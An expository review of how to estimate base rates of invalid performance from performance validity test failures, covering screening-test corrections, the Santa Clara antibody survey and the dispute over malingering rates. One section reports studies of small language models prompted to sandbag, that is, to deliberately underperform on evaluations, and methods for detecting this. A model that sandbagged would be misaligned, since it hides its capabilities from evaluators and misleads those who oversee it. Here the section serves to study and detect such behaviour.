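Denney presents a model by the psychologist Richard Frederick that helps explain why so many fakers score near or above chance. The model separates motivation from effort. A person who wants to fail and works at it has to identify the right answer on each item and pick the other one, which can push the score below chance. A person who wants to fail but makes little effort may answer without looking at the items, which Frederick calls an irrelevant response style. On a two-choice test, this leads to a score of about half. For example, someone who always points at the upper drawing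 will get 25 out of 50 if the right answers are evenly split between top and bottom.

### Small language models told to underperform

Evaluators of AI models worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a capability evaluation. Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a wrong answer looks the same whether the model is concealing the right one or never knew it. But the two cases could produce different scores over hundreds of multiple-choice questions, because a model that doesn't know the answers would score at chance, while one that avoids the right answers would score below it.

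In *Below-Chance Blindness*, the independent researcher Cacioli (2026) tested this on three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level test with ten options per question, so chance is 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, giving 24,000 answers in all. One set of instructions told the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model.

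Before collecting the data, he decided that the idea would pass if at least 3 of the 12 model-subject combinations scored significantly below chance under that instruction. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law. Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as under honest instructions on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama's accuracy fell, for example from 49.2% to 30.0% in economics, but remained well above chance.

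Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct, on about 167 questions per subject. Qwen's accuracy then fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's to 3.0% in both psychology and economics. He writes that these two models' scores would remain significant after his correction for multiple tests, but by the binomial calculation only four of the eight do, and Qwen's 12.0% in law is above the 10% expected by chance. His main point still holds, because over all four subjects Qwen got about 38 of 668 questions right and Phi about 33, where chance would give 67. Llama never fell below 10%.

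So at least two of these models can avoid right answers when the instruction spells out how, but they don't when simply told to underperform. Cacioli suggests that a model can satisfy a vague instruction to do badly by adding noise or following a crude habit, and neither would push its score below chance.

An evaluator using this method should also choose questions that the model is likely to know. Almost everyone knows the right answers on the TOMM, so a faker has many right answers to avoid, but MMLU-Pro is hard for small models. Llama's honest accuracy in law was 26.4%, about what it would score by knowing 18% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. If it avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the rest, it would score about 8.2%. With 500 questions, Cacioli's strict test requires an accuracy of about 6% or less, so it would usually miss this faking. The difficulty can't explain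 his negative result, though, since no score fell even slightly below chance.

### A shift towards certain letters

When told to underperform, Llama favoured certain letters, a pattern that accuracy alone doesn't show. It chose E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%, whereas under honest instructions it used the ten letters about equally. Its accuracy in physics rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was correct and fell by 22.7 points where A was correct. A model avoiding correct answers would have done badly wherever they appeared. Llama behaved more like an examinee who always picks the upper of two drawings, regardless of which is correct.

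MMLU-Pro prints its options in a fixed order, so the wrong answers at E and F might have been more attractive than the others. Cacioli (2026) checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by rotating the options of the same 2,000 questions so that each answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. After the rotation, its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its overall accuracy under honest instructions was 38.0%.

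The test he had chosen in advance as decisive gave an ambiguous result. It required Llama to give the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, but Llama did so on only 37.3%. Its choice followed the content to its new letter on 19.7% of questions and did neither on the remaining 43.0%. The threshold was too strict for a preference that isn't absolute, because even if Llama had drawn a letter at random each time from its lopsided distribution, it would have repeated its letter on about 31% of questions. The results therefore fit a strong preference for E, with some influence from the content.

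Cacioli proposes measuring the shift by entropy, which here is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681. Qwen's and Phi's hardly changed, but neither did their behaviour, so the evidence for this signature comes only from Llama, the one model that followed the instruction. The details also varied between experiments. In the first, Phi's preference for J grew when it was told to underperform, but in the second, J was no longer its most common choice.

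A model told exactly how to avoid correct answers may still not do so. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave six different instructions to Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. One was to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one, which is what a person has to do to score below chance. Given this instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance. Llama-3.1-8B chose I on 87.4%. Both models also chose I every time when they were given the answer format without any question. Cacioli can't say whether the models chose I so often because the two-step instruction was too complex for them or for some other reason.

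When Cacioli asked for a random letter, both models always chose E, so a model can settle on one letter for reasons other than sandbagging. He acknowledges that the false positive rate of the entropy measure is unknown. It can't be calculated from the number of options, as it can for a below-chance test, so an evaluator would have to measure it on models known to be honest. Low entropy is therefore more like an ordinary PVT failure than a below-chance score, because it is a reason to distrust the accuracy figure but not evidence that the model knew the answers.

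### Larger models

All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and prompted them to underperform. No one appears to have published a below-chance test on a much larger model. Cacioli thinks a more capable model might avoid right answers based on their content, which could push its score below chance. It might equally aim for a believable score. When he told the two Llama models to imitate a weaker model, they scored 14.2% and 18.5%, low but above chance, and a stronger model could presumably do this without choosing mostly one letter. *Propensities Please* (2026) tries to show only that a model has a propensity to sandbag, not that it sandbagged on a particular evaluation, because the model's true capability may be unknown.

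In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for odd patterns of answers instead of low scores. They used responses from 192 models, with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, to estimate the difficulty of each item in eight safety benchmarks. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones then looks suspicious, even if its total score is normal. They report catching at least 80% of runs in which a prompt had told a model to be extra cautious on only some of the items. A model that changed its behaviour evenly across all items would need a different check, such as a comparison with its own earlier results.

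These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they have no chance level for a score to fall below. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to set their cutoff at the lowest 10% of a group of 171 models. One in ten of that group would fail even if none were sandbagging.

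## Correcting a failure rate for false positives and misses

Unlike the below-chance rule, an ordinary cutoff needs accuracy figures from earlier studies. A researcher can use these to estimate the base rate from a failure rate. The standard method comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction.

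### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The failure rate is an average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, weighted by the base rate. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

**failure rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate**

and solving for the base rate gives the estimator:

**base rate = (failure rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

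The numerator is the failure rate minus the false positive rate. Valid performers fail at the false positive rate, so only the excess indicates invalid performance. The denominator is the gap between the failure rates of invalid and valid performers. At a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90, the gap is 0.59, so each extra percentage point of invalid performers raises the failure rate by 0.59 points. Dividing the excess by 0.59 therefore gives the proportion of invalid performers. A failure rate of 15.9% gives (0.159 − 0.10) ÷ 0.59 = 10%, the base rate in the example of a thousand examinees.

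If valid and invalid performers fail equally often, the formula has a zero denominator and gives no estimate. Rogan and Gladen would not have called such a procedure a test. Its failure rate is the same whatever the base rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

The correction can go in either direction because false positives raise the failure rate and misses lower it. With a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90, the two errors cancel at a base rate of about 24%. The failure rate overestimates the base rate when the base rate is below 24% and underestimates it when the base rate is higher. Roor (2024), in *Performance Validity in Clinical Neuropsychological Assessment*, puts the failure rate in forensic settings at around 40%, which would correct to 51%.

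### A failure rate of 16% in routine care

The best failure rate to try this on is the pooled rate from Roor and colleagues, which was 16% (95% confidence interval 14% to 19%). It comes from 47 studies that tested adults in ordinary clinical care with one of five stand-alone PVTs and excluded legal cases and military veterans. The table shows the implied base rate under different assumptions about the tests.

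| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.50 | Sensitivity 0.69 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| 1.00 | 32% | 23% | 18% |

The middle column uses the typical sensitivity from Sollman and Berry's meta-analysis. If the specificity is also typical, about 10% of these patients performed invalidly and 44% of the failures were true positives. At a specificity of 0.95, those figures rise to 17% and 74%. At 0.84, all the failures were false positives. Few validation studies are precise enough to distinguish these three specificities with much confidence.

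Roor and colleagues don't make this correction. In their worked example, they use a failure rate of 10% as the base rate for a patient with epilepsy who has no incentive to fail, and get a positive predictive value of 43%. For a second patient, who has a disability claim pending, they use 16% and get 57%. But they assume a specificity of 0.90, so 10% of patients would fail even if all of them performed validly. The first patient's estimated base rate should therefore be zero, and so should the predictive value. For the second patient, the estimated base rate should be 10% and the predictive value 44%.

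The same confusion affects a comparison in their discussion. After removing two samples that they thought prone to false positives, they got a pooled failure rate of 15%, which they note matches the median base rate of invalid performance that 178 neuropsychologists estimated in a survey. But at a specificity of 0.90, a failure rate of 15% corrects to a base rate of 8.5%, which is closer to the 8% in an older survey. The corrected rate would match the newer survey's 15% only if specificity were about 0.945.

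The interval of 14% to 19% is for the average failure rate across these clinics, and it is a poor guide to the rate at any particular one. Failure rates in the individual studies ranged from zero to over 50%. A rough calculation from the reported between-study variance suggests that 95% of similar clinics would have failure rates between 2% and 40%.

Roor and colleagues also break the rate down by test, diagnosis and incentive. The last column below uses the same sensitivity (0.69) and specificity (0.90) for every row.

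| Group | Failure rate (95% interval) | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word Memory Test | 25% (19–32) | 25% |
| Medical Symptom Validity Test | 18% (13–23) | 14% |
| Test of Memory Malingering | 9% (6–12) | −2% |
| Victoria Symptom Validity Test | 9% (7–12) | −2% |
| Functional seizures | 33% (24–43) | 39% |
| Assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 17% (11–23) | 12% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 17% (10–25) | 12% |
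| Multiple sclerosis | 13% (9–18) | 5% |
| Epilepsy | 11% (6–16) | 2% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 9% (4–16) | −2% |
| Parkinson's disease | 6% (1–15) | −7% |
| Patients with external incentives excluded | 10% (5–15) | 0% |
| All other studies | 16% (13–19) | 10% |

(Functional seizures, also called psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, look like epileptic ones but don't come from the abnormal electrical activity that defines epilepsy.)

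The comparison by incentive is more robust than the estimate in either of its two rows. If a test is equally accurate in both groups, subtracting one failure rate from the other cancels the false positive rate, and the difference in base rates is the difference in failure rates divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here, that is six points divided by 0.59, or about ten points. A divisor between 0.5 and 0.8 would give 7.5 to 12 points, so the conclusion that invalid performance is more common among people with incentives doesn't depend on knowing the specificity exactly. The evidence for the six-point difference is limited, though. Only four studies, with 211 patients, excluded people with incentives, and the difference is only about two standard errors. The comparison group is also mixed, because a quarter of all the studies never mentioned incentives.

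### Estimates below zero or above 100%

The row for the TOMM must contain an error, because a base rate can't be negative. At a specificity of 0.90, 10% of valid performers fail, and invalid performers presumably fail at least as often, since the test is meant to detect them. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so it can't be lower than 10%, whatever the base rate, but it was 9%. Because the false positive rate can't exceed the overall failure rate, the TOMM's specificity in these patients must have been at least 0.91. Calculating this lower bound requires no labelled cases and no estimate of sensitivity.

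Sampling error weakens the floor a little. The interval for the TOMM reaches 12%, so the pooled data are still just compatible with a specificity of 0.90. Some individual studies are harder to reconcile with it. In a Spanish sample of 77 patients with substance-use disorders, 36 of whom were applying for disability payments, only one failed. If the specificity were 0.90 and all 77 had performed validly, one or fewer failures would occur about three times in a thousand.

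The formula can also give an answer above 100%, when the failure rate exceeds the assumed sensitivity. Among the 64 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders in Roor and colleagues' data, 72% failed the Word Memory Test, which corrects to a base rate of 105%. Failure was associated with more severe psychiatric symptoms, and a specificity far below 0.90 is a much more likely explanation than every patient performing invalidly. Roor and colleagues removed this sample and one other as prone to false positives, and their table labels the remaining 6,399 patients as "probable no risk" of false positives. At a specificity of 0.90, roughly 590 of the about 960 failures among those patients would be false positives.

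Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible estimate, such as a negative one, as evidence that the assumed accuracy is wrong for the people being tested. They advise excluding combinations of sensitivity and specificity that produce such estimates from any analysis. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero and reporting that nobody was performing invalidly would discard its most useful information.

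Comparing two tests can rule out combinations of accuracy figures that look acceptable for each test separately. At a specificity of 0.90, a 25% failure rate on the Word Memory Test requires a base rate of at least 16.7%, even if the test catches every invalid performer. At a sensitivity of 0.69, a 9% failure rate on the TOMM allows a base rate of at most 13%. So if the patients who took the two tests had the same base rate, at least one of these accuracy figures must be wrong. Their base rates may have differed, because different clinics favour different tests, but there was also a gap in one rehabilitation clinic that used both, where 31% of 81 patients with brain injuries failed the Word Memory Test and 8% of 39 failed the TOMM. Roor and colleagues attribute the overall gap to the Word Memory Test's higher sensitivity and the TOMM's higher specificity. If they are right, it is a mistake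 to use a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90 in every row of the table, and anyone correcting a clinic's failure rate should use figures for the test that the clinic gave.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The failure rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples, and error in any of them carries over into the base rate. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance:

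**variance = [F(1 − F)/n + Se(1 − Se)B²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − B)²/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²**

F is the failure rate among n examinees, and B is the corrected base rate. Se is the sensitivity, measured on m people known to be invalid, and Sp is the specificity, measured on r people known to be valid. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose 16% of 1,000 examinees fail a test, and a validation study with 100 invalid and 100 valid cases found a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected estimate is that 10% of the examinees are invalid cases. Its variance is 0.00254, the sum of 0.00039 from sampling error in the failure rate, 0.00006 from error in the sensitivity and 0.00209 from error in the specificity. The standard error is therefore 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 20%. Error in the specificity accounts for 82% of the variance.

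| Data | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examinees, 100 invalid and 100 valid cases | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 examinees instead of 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 invalid cases instead of 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 valid cases instead of 100 | 2.6 points |
| 20 valid cases instead of 100 | 10.4 points |

Specificity matters so much because about 90% of examinees are valid performers. A one-point error in specificity shifts the estimate by about 1.5 points, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by less than 0.2. A clinic that wants to know its base rate would therefore gain very little from testing ten times as many patients, but a lot from a larger study of honest patients like its own.

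Edwards and colleagues' example is just as imprecise, although HIV has a proper reference test. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The specificity came from a study with only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence, which depends largely on that one false positive, is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

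### When only a range is known

A standard error accounts for random sampling error in the validation study, but not for faults in how researchers label cases or choose which ones to keep. A more cautious approach is to assume only that the sensitivity and specificity lie within certain ranges, and to work out every base rate consistent with those ranges and the observed failure rate. Economists and statisticians call this partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) describes it as inference from "weak but credible assumptions".

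If the specificity is known and the false positive rate (one minus the specificity) is below the failure rate, a higher sensitivity always means a lower base rate, so the two ends of the sensitivity range give the bounds on the base rate. With a failure rate of 16%, a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.90, the base rate is between 7.5% and 15%. Even with perfect sensitivity it would be 6.7%, so at this specificity some of the patients must have performed invalidly.

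The bounds are much wider if the specificity is uncertain too. The base rate is lowest when the specificity is at the bottom of its range and the sensitivity is at the top, and highest in the opposite case. If the sensitivity range is unchanged and the specificity is between 0.85 and 0.95, the base rate is between 1.3% and 24%. If we assume only that the sensitivity is at least 0.50, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

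Sometimes the validation data rule out part of the range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) covers tests validated against another fallible test, as PVTs usually are. It shows that the sensitivity and specificity of such a test are linked, and that ignoring the link makes the bounds on prevalence wider than necessary.

Suppose half of a validation sample performed invalidly, and 40% of the whole sample failed the new test. The sensitivity and the false positive rate must then average 40%, so a sensitivity of 0.65 implies a false positive rate of 0.15, and a sensitivity of 0.75 implies one of 0.05. A clinic with a failure rate of 16% would then have a base rate between 2.0% and 15.7%. Letting the sensitivity and the false positive rate vary independently would raise the upper bound to 18.3%, because it would allow a sensitivity of 0.65 with a false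 positive rate of 0.05, which the validation data exclude. The narrower range depends on knowing that half of the validation sample was invalid, and for PVTs that proportion is in doubt.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A Covid-19 survey is the standard example of how false positives can distort a low rate. In early April 2020, Stanford researchers tested volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) report in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias* that 50 of 3,330 people, or 1.5%, tested positive. At that rate, about 29,000 people in the county would have been exposed, although it had fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases at the time.

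The Stanford team also reweighted the sample to match the county's population, which raised the effective count of positives from 50 to 94. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) reports that the team claimed an infection rate between 2.49% and 4.16%, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This mattered for policy because a higher infection rate meant that the virus had killed a smaller share of the people who caught it.

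The test was far more specific than any PVT, with an estimated false positive rate of about 0.5%, but only 1.5% of the sample tested positive. If the sensitivity was 0.80, for example, the estimated prevalence is 1.3% with a specificity of 0.995, 0.6% with a specificity of 0.99, and zero with a specificity of 0.985. A drop of one percentage point in specificity is therefore enough for false positives to account for every positive result.

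After criticism, the team revised its interval to 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives 0.3% to 2.4%, and attributes most of the extra width to possible variation in the test's accuracy between laboratories. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalyses one of the team's original scenarios and estimates 1.89%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. It also criticises the team for reweighting the positives before correcting for the test's errors, which can make the result look more certain than it is. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) accepts intervals that exclude zero only on the assumption that the true false positive rate was close to the estimated 0.5%.

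Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend estimating the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each and updates them jointly using the survey and the validation data. The estimated prevalence can't fall below zero, because its starting distribution gives negative values no probability. They add a hierarchical model, in which the survey and each validation study have their own specificities, all drawn from a common distribution. The more the validation studies differ, the less certain the survey's specificity is, and the wider the interval for the prevalence. These methods don't correct for the bias that arises because people volunteered for the survey, perhaps because they suspected they had been ill. Gelman and Carpenter write that no adjustment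 can remove that bias without strong assumptions.

False positives are a bigger problem for PVT failure rates than for the Santa Clara antibody result. On the best estimates of accuracy, they made up about a third of the positive antibody tests, whereas at a specificity of 0.90 they make up 56% of PVT failures in routine care. Specificity is also harder to measure for PVTs. Antibody researchers could measure it with blood taken before the pandemic, which was certain to be free of the antibodies, but psychologists have no comparable group of people whose performance is certain to be valid.

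The hierarchical model suits PVTs well because their specificity clearly varies between groups of patients. Suppose specificity varies between clinics with a standard deviation of three percentage points. In the example with 1,000 examinees, this variation, which Rogan and Gladen's formula does not account for, would raise the standard error of the estimated base rate from 5 points to almost 7.

### The dispute over what clinical failures mean

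McWhirter, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) collected failure rates in *Performance validity test failure in clinical populations*, three years before Roor and colleagues did, and took them as a reason to doubt the tests. They are doctors who see patients with functional disorders, in which symptoms such as seizures or weakness occur without the structural disease that would normally explain them. They reviewed 69 studies, covering 45 tests or indices, and sorted the results by diagnosis. They left out studies in which at least half of the participants were known to be suing or seeking benefits. For some tests and groups, more than 25% of patients failed. They concluded that failure was no more common in functional disorders than in conditions such as epilepsy.

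They doubt that so many patients were simply not trying. They think patients can also fail PVTs because of memory impairment, apathy, or fatigue, or because pain or other symptoms take up their attention. They suggest that some functional patients may even fail because they try too hard, just as some of their patients with leg weakness get weaker the more they try to move their legs. They stress that an ordinary failure doesn't show that the patient intended to fail.

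Two groups of neuropsychologists objected. Kemp and Kapur (2020), in *Response to McWhirter et al*, complained that one person had done the whole search and extracted all the data, with no check for mistakes, and that the review did not indicate the quality of the studies. McWhirter and colleagues replied that this would matter only if it had changed the conclusions. They had already included two of the four papers the letter cited, and a third came out too late. Their search had missed the fourth, a study of 45 patients with dementia, but its failure rate of 11% fitted their conclusions.

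Larrabee, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *Response to McWhirter et al (2020)*, objected to the interpretation. Their co-authors include Elisabeth Sherman, who helped write both versions of the malingering criteria. They described the review as finding "high false positive" rates above 25%, and rejected the idea that PVTs are demanding tests of attention. McWhirter and colleagues replied that this misrepresented them, because they had found that failure was reasonably common but had not claimed that every rate was that high. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since everyone who signed the letter consults in legal cases and three of the four reviewers give medical testimony in court.

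The letter's phrase is also arithmetically wrong, because the review reports failure rates, and a failure rate equals the false positive rate only if nobody in the sample performed invalidly. McWhirter and colleagues dislike the term "false positive" because it presupposes that the tests measure effort. Yet they accept that a patient who fails a PVT has produced unusable results on the other tests, and compare this to a patient who moves during a brain scan. A patient who fails because she is too distracted by pain to show what she can do is a true positive if the test is meant to detect invalid performance from any cause, but a false positive if it is meant to detect malingering. Much of the disagreement is about which of these the tests are supposed to detect.

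The correction depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate malingering or invalid performance from all causes. A validation study that uses malingering criteria can't classify a patient as malingering if she performs invalidly but has no incentive. If it counts her as valid, her failure lowers the test's estimated specificity. A researcher who uses that specificity to correct a clinic's failure rate will subtract failures like hers, so the corrected rate doesn't measure invalid performance from all causes.

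Some of the best evidence on whether impairment or distraction causes many failures comes from people who badly want to pass. Almost none of them should be underperforming on purpose, so their failure rate is close to a false positive rate. McWhirter and colleagues include a study of parents with intellectual deficits who were trying to regain custody of their children. Among those with an IQ above 70, 2% of 276 failed the Medical Symptom Validity Test and 5% of 223 failed the Word Memory Test. This suggests that above that IQ, low ability alone rarely causes failure, although Paul Green, who developed both tests, co-wrote the study. But about 10% of patients with Parkinson's disease failed the Medical Symptom Validity Test while being considered for brain surgery that might help them.

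*Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* reports that 29% (18 of 62) of patients with cognitive impairment failed, against 5% (2 of 37) of those without. This could be because impairment causes failure, or because performing invalidly lowers the scores that lead to a finding of impairment. The patients who failed had more brain lesions than the unimpaired group, so their disease was real. If only the most impaired were failing, one might expect them to differ in disease or cognitive scores from the impaired patients who passed. They did not, but 18 people are too few to exclude a difference.

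Roor and colleagues attribute some of the high rates in the earlier review to its methods. The review included people with dementia or intellectual disability, mixed stand-alone PVTs with indicators taken from ordinary ability tests, and did not calculate weighted averages. The cutoffs also varied. On one such indicator, Reliable Digit Span, the review's pooled failure rate among people with mild cognitive impairment was 16% at one cutoff and 1% at a stricter one.

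They also dispute McWhirter and colleagues' earlier claim that patients with functional disorders fail no more often than others, since their own pooled rates are 33% for functional seizures and 11% for epilepsy. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tests. By a count from their list of studies, 90% of the patients with functional seizures took the Word Memory Test, which has the highest failure rate of the five tests, while 77% of the patients with epilepsy took the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, which has one of the lowest. On the Word Memory Test alone, 38% of patients with functional seizures failed, compared with 20% of those with epilepsy. McWhirter and colleagues' figures show a similar gap on that test (44% against 19%) but none on the TOMM (10% against 13%). The earlier claim therefore holds for the TOMM but not for the Word Memory Test, and the later pooled rates overstate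 the difference.

Pick, Millman and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, gave the Medical Symptom Validity Test to 50 people with functional seizures, 50 with functional motor symptoms, 50 with depression or anxiety, and 50 healthy volunteers. The pass rates did not differ significantly. Both functional groups did worse than the controls on a test of sustained attention, which counts against the theory that poor attention makes such patients fail PVTs, at least for deficits of this size. The pass rates also suggest that the 33% isn't a fixed feature of functional seizures. But most of these patients had volunteered in response to adverts, and nothing in their treatment or income depended on the result. Patients referred by a doctor, some with disability claims pending, could well fail more often.

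## Choosing a base rate for one person's result

A psychologist interpreting one claimant's failed PVT needs a base rate. Roor and colleagues supply a failure rate for ordinary patients, but people seeking compensation perform invalidly more often, and psychologists disagree about how much more. Some put the rate for these claimants at 40 ± 10%, and others at 15 ± 15%. *Invalid Response Set, Malingering, and Related Base Rate in Psychological Injury I*, a later review of PVT studies, still lists both as the field's two major estimates.

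The table shows what each rate would imply if it were the base rate of invalid performance and the test had a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90. A failure multiplies the odds of invalid performance by 0.69 ÷ 0.10, or 6.9, and a pass multiplies them by 0.31 ÷ 0.90, or 0.34.

| Base rate | Odds before the test | Odds after a failure | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
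|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.18 | 1.22 | 55% | 6% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 2.96 | 75% | 13% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 4.60 | 82% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 6.90 | 87% | 26% |

At a base rate of 15%, a failure is only slightly more likely than not to reflect invalid performance. At 40%, more than four in five failures do. Across the full ranges, a base rate between 30% and 50% gives a probability between 75% and 87%, while one between zero and 30% gives anything from zero to 75%.

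### The case for 40%

The higher figure began with a survey by Mittenberg and colleagues (2002), which asked members of the American Board of Clinical Neuropsychology how many of their cases in the past year had involved probable malingering or symptom exaggeration. The 131 who replied had seen 33,531 cases. They estimated rates of 8% for medical cases, 19% for criminal cases, 29% for personal injury cases and 30% for disability cases. Their estimate for mild head injury was 39%, or 41% after an adjustment for who had referred the cases, but only about 9% for moderate and severe head injury.

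Young (2015), in *Malingering in Forensic Disability-Related Assessments*, objects that the survey never defined malingering or exaggeration and counted them together without asking how severe the exaggeration was. The survey also measured practitioners' conclusions about their examinees, and nobody checked whether those conclusions were right.

Larrabee then reviewed 11 studies of 1,363 people seeking compensation for mild head injuries, and found that an average of 40% had a "motivated performance deficit suggestive of malingering". In 2009, Larrabee, Millis and Meyers combined this review with the survey and some newer studies, and called 40 ± 10% a "new magical number". They found the results impressively consistent.

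The studies are less consistent than they look. According to Young, rates in the 11 studies ranged from 15% to 64%, well outside the slogan's range of 30% to 50%. The newer studies also counted different things. In one, 54% of disability applicants failed at least one of two tests. In another, 57% of people with suspected solvent or similar poisoning failed at least one of three. A third reached exactly 40% by adding 33.3% "probable" malingerers to 6.7% "definite" ones. When one study counts single failures and another counts people who meet a full set of criteria, similar rates may be a coincidence.

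Young reports that 41 of the 95 people in Larrabee's own sample were malingerers, a base rate of 43%, and counters that only 24 were definite, which makes 25%. But Young's table of recent studies includes a later paper by Larrabee with the same counts, 24 definite and 17 probable malingerers, plus 54 patients who were not suing anyone. If these are the same 95 people, which seems likely given the matching counts, both percentages are meaningless as base rates because they depend on how many patients Larrabee chose for comparison.

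### The case for 15%

Young arrived at 15% by taking the middle of three figures, of about 10%, 15% and just over 20%.

The 10% figure comes from a 2015 book on disability examinations by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. Studies in the book found rates of 14% to 60% for failed validity tests and similar signs. The book nevertheless estimates that stricter screening would exclude about 10% of applicants from benefits. Because this estimate is about benefit decisions, it could be correct even if far more than 10% of applicants performed invalidly.

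The 15% is the upper end of the range Young had reached in a book the year before. The studies he used averaged 7%, because he counted only definite malingerers. In one of them, for example, up to 36% of 508 patients with chronic pain were probable or definite malingerers, but only 10% were definite.

The third figure, 23%, is the mean of the rates from 13 studies from 2014 and 2015, which ranged from 3% to 59%. None was designed to measure prevalence, so Young extracted the percentages himself. Some of his choices are hard to defend. The 59% uses Larrabee's 24 definite malingerers again, but divides them by the 41 people already classified as malingerers. Another study's rate is 50% because it had 50 people who failed and 50 who passed, and Young himself wonders whether the researchers had capped both groups at 50. Without these two studies, the mean is 17%.

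Other choices lower the figure. In two of the studies he counted only definite malingerers (3% and 5%) and left out probable ones (39% and 30%), although elsewhere he counted everyone who had failed two or more PVTs. Adding the probable cases back raises the mean of the remaining 11 studies to about 24%, so his mistakes roughly cancel out. But the average still combines litigants with military veterans having ordinary assessments, so it is unclear whom it describes.

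The "± 15" and "± 10" are rough descriptions of how much settings vary, not confidence intervals. Both camps have a professional interest in the answer. Larrabee consults in legal cases, while Young does mostly rehabilitation and some work for plaintiffs.

Young and Larrabee disagree less than their estimates of 15% and 40 ± 10% suggest. Young accepts a rate towards 40% for people whose complaints persist after a mild head injury, the group that Larrabee had reviewed, and writes that problematic presentations of all kinds might be more common than 40 ± 10%. His 15% is an estimate of outright malingering, whereas Larrabee and his colleagues described theirs as covering "invalid neuropsychological data/probable malingering". A psychologist interpreting a PVT needs the rate of invalid performance, so an estimate of the broader category is closer to what the calculation requires.

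### One group of claimants, two base rates

The base rate for the same group of people can vary widely depending on how malingering is defined. In Chafetz's sample of 161 disability claimants, mentioned earlier, 38.5% were classified as probable or definite malingerers, but only 15% (24 people) as definite.

Counting only the definite cases gives the correct rate only if none of the probable cases were malingering and the criteria missed nobody. That is unlikely, because "definite" usually requires a score below chance, which most suspected malingerers don't produce. If both categories are counted, the rate is correct only when they wrongly include as many people as they miss. If three-quarters of the 38 probable cases were malingering and the criteria missed nobody, the rate would be 33%.

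The definition of "malingerer" also changes the test's accuracy. Suppose 69% of both the definite and the probable malingerers fail a PVT, and 10% of the other 99 claimants do. About 53 people fail, of whom 17 are definite malingerers, 26 are probable ones and 10 are neither. Someone who failed has an 81% chance of being a definite or probable malingerer, and a 31% chance of being a definite one (40% if all the definite ones fail). A psychologist who combines the 15% base rate for definite malingerers with the usual likelihood ratio of 6.9 gets 55%, which is wrong under either definition. If only the definite cases count as malingerers, the probable ones who fail become false positives, and the likelihood ratio drops to 2.6.

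The number of failures required matters as much. A forensic psychiatry practice in Lexington, Kentucky, evaluated 1,300 people between 2014 and 2021, mostly for workers' compensation or head injury claims. Its researchers counted anyone who failed at least three validity scales as malingering, and assumed an incentive because every case was a legal one. This rule classified 317 people (24.4%) as malingering. It was less strict than it may sound, because the practice's twelve scales came from only four instruments, and two of the scales came from the TOMM. Someone who failed both TOMM scales needed just one more failure.

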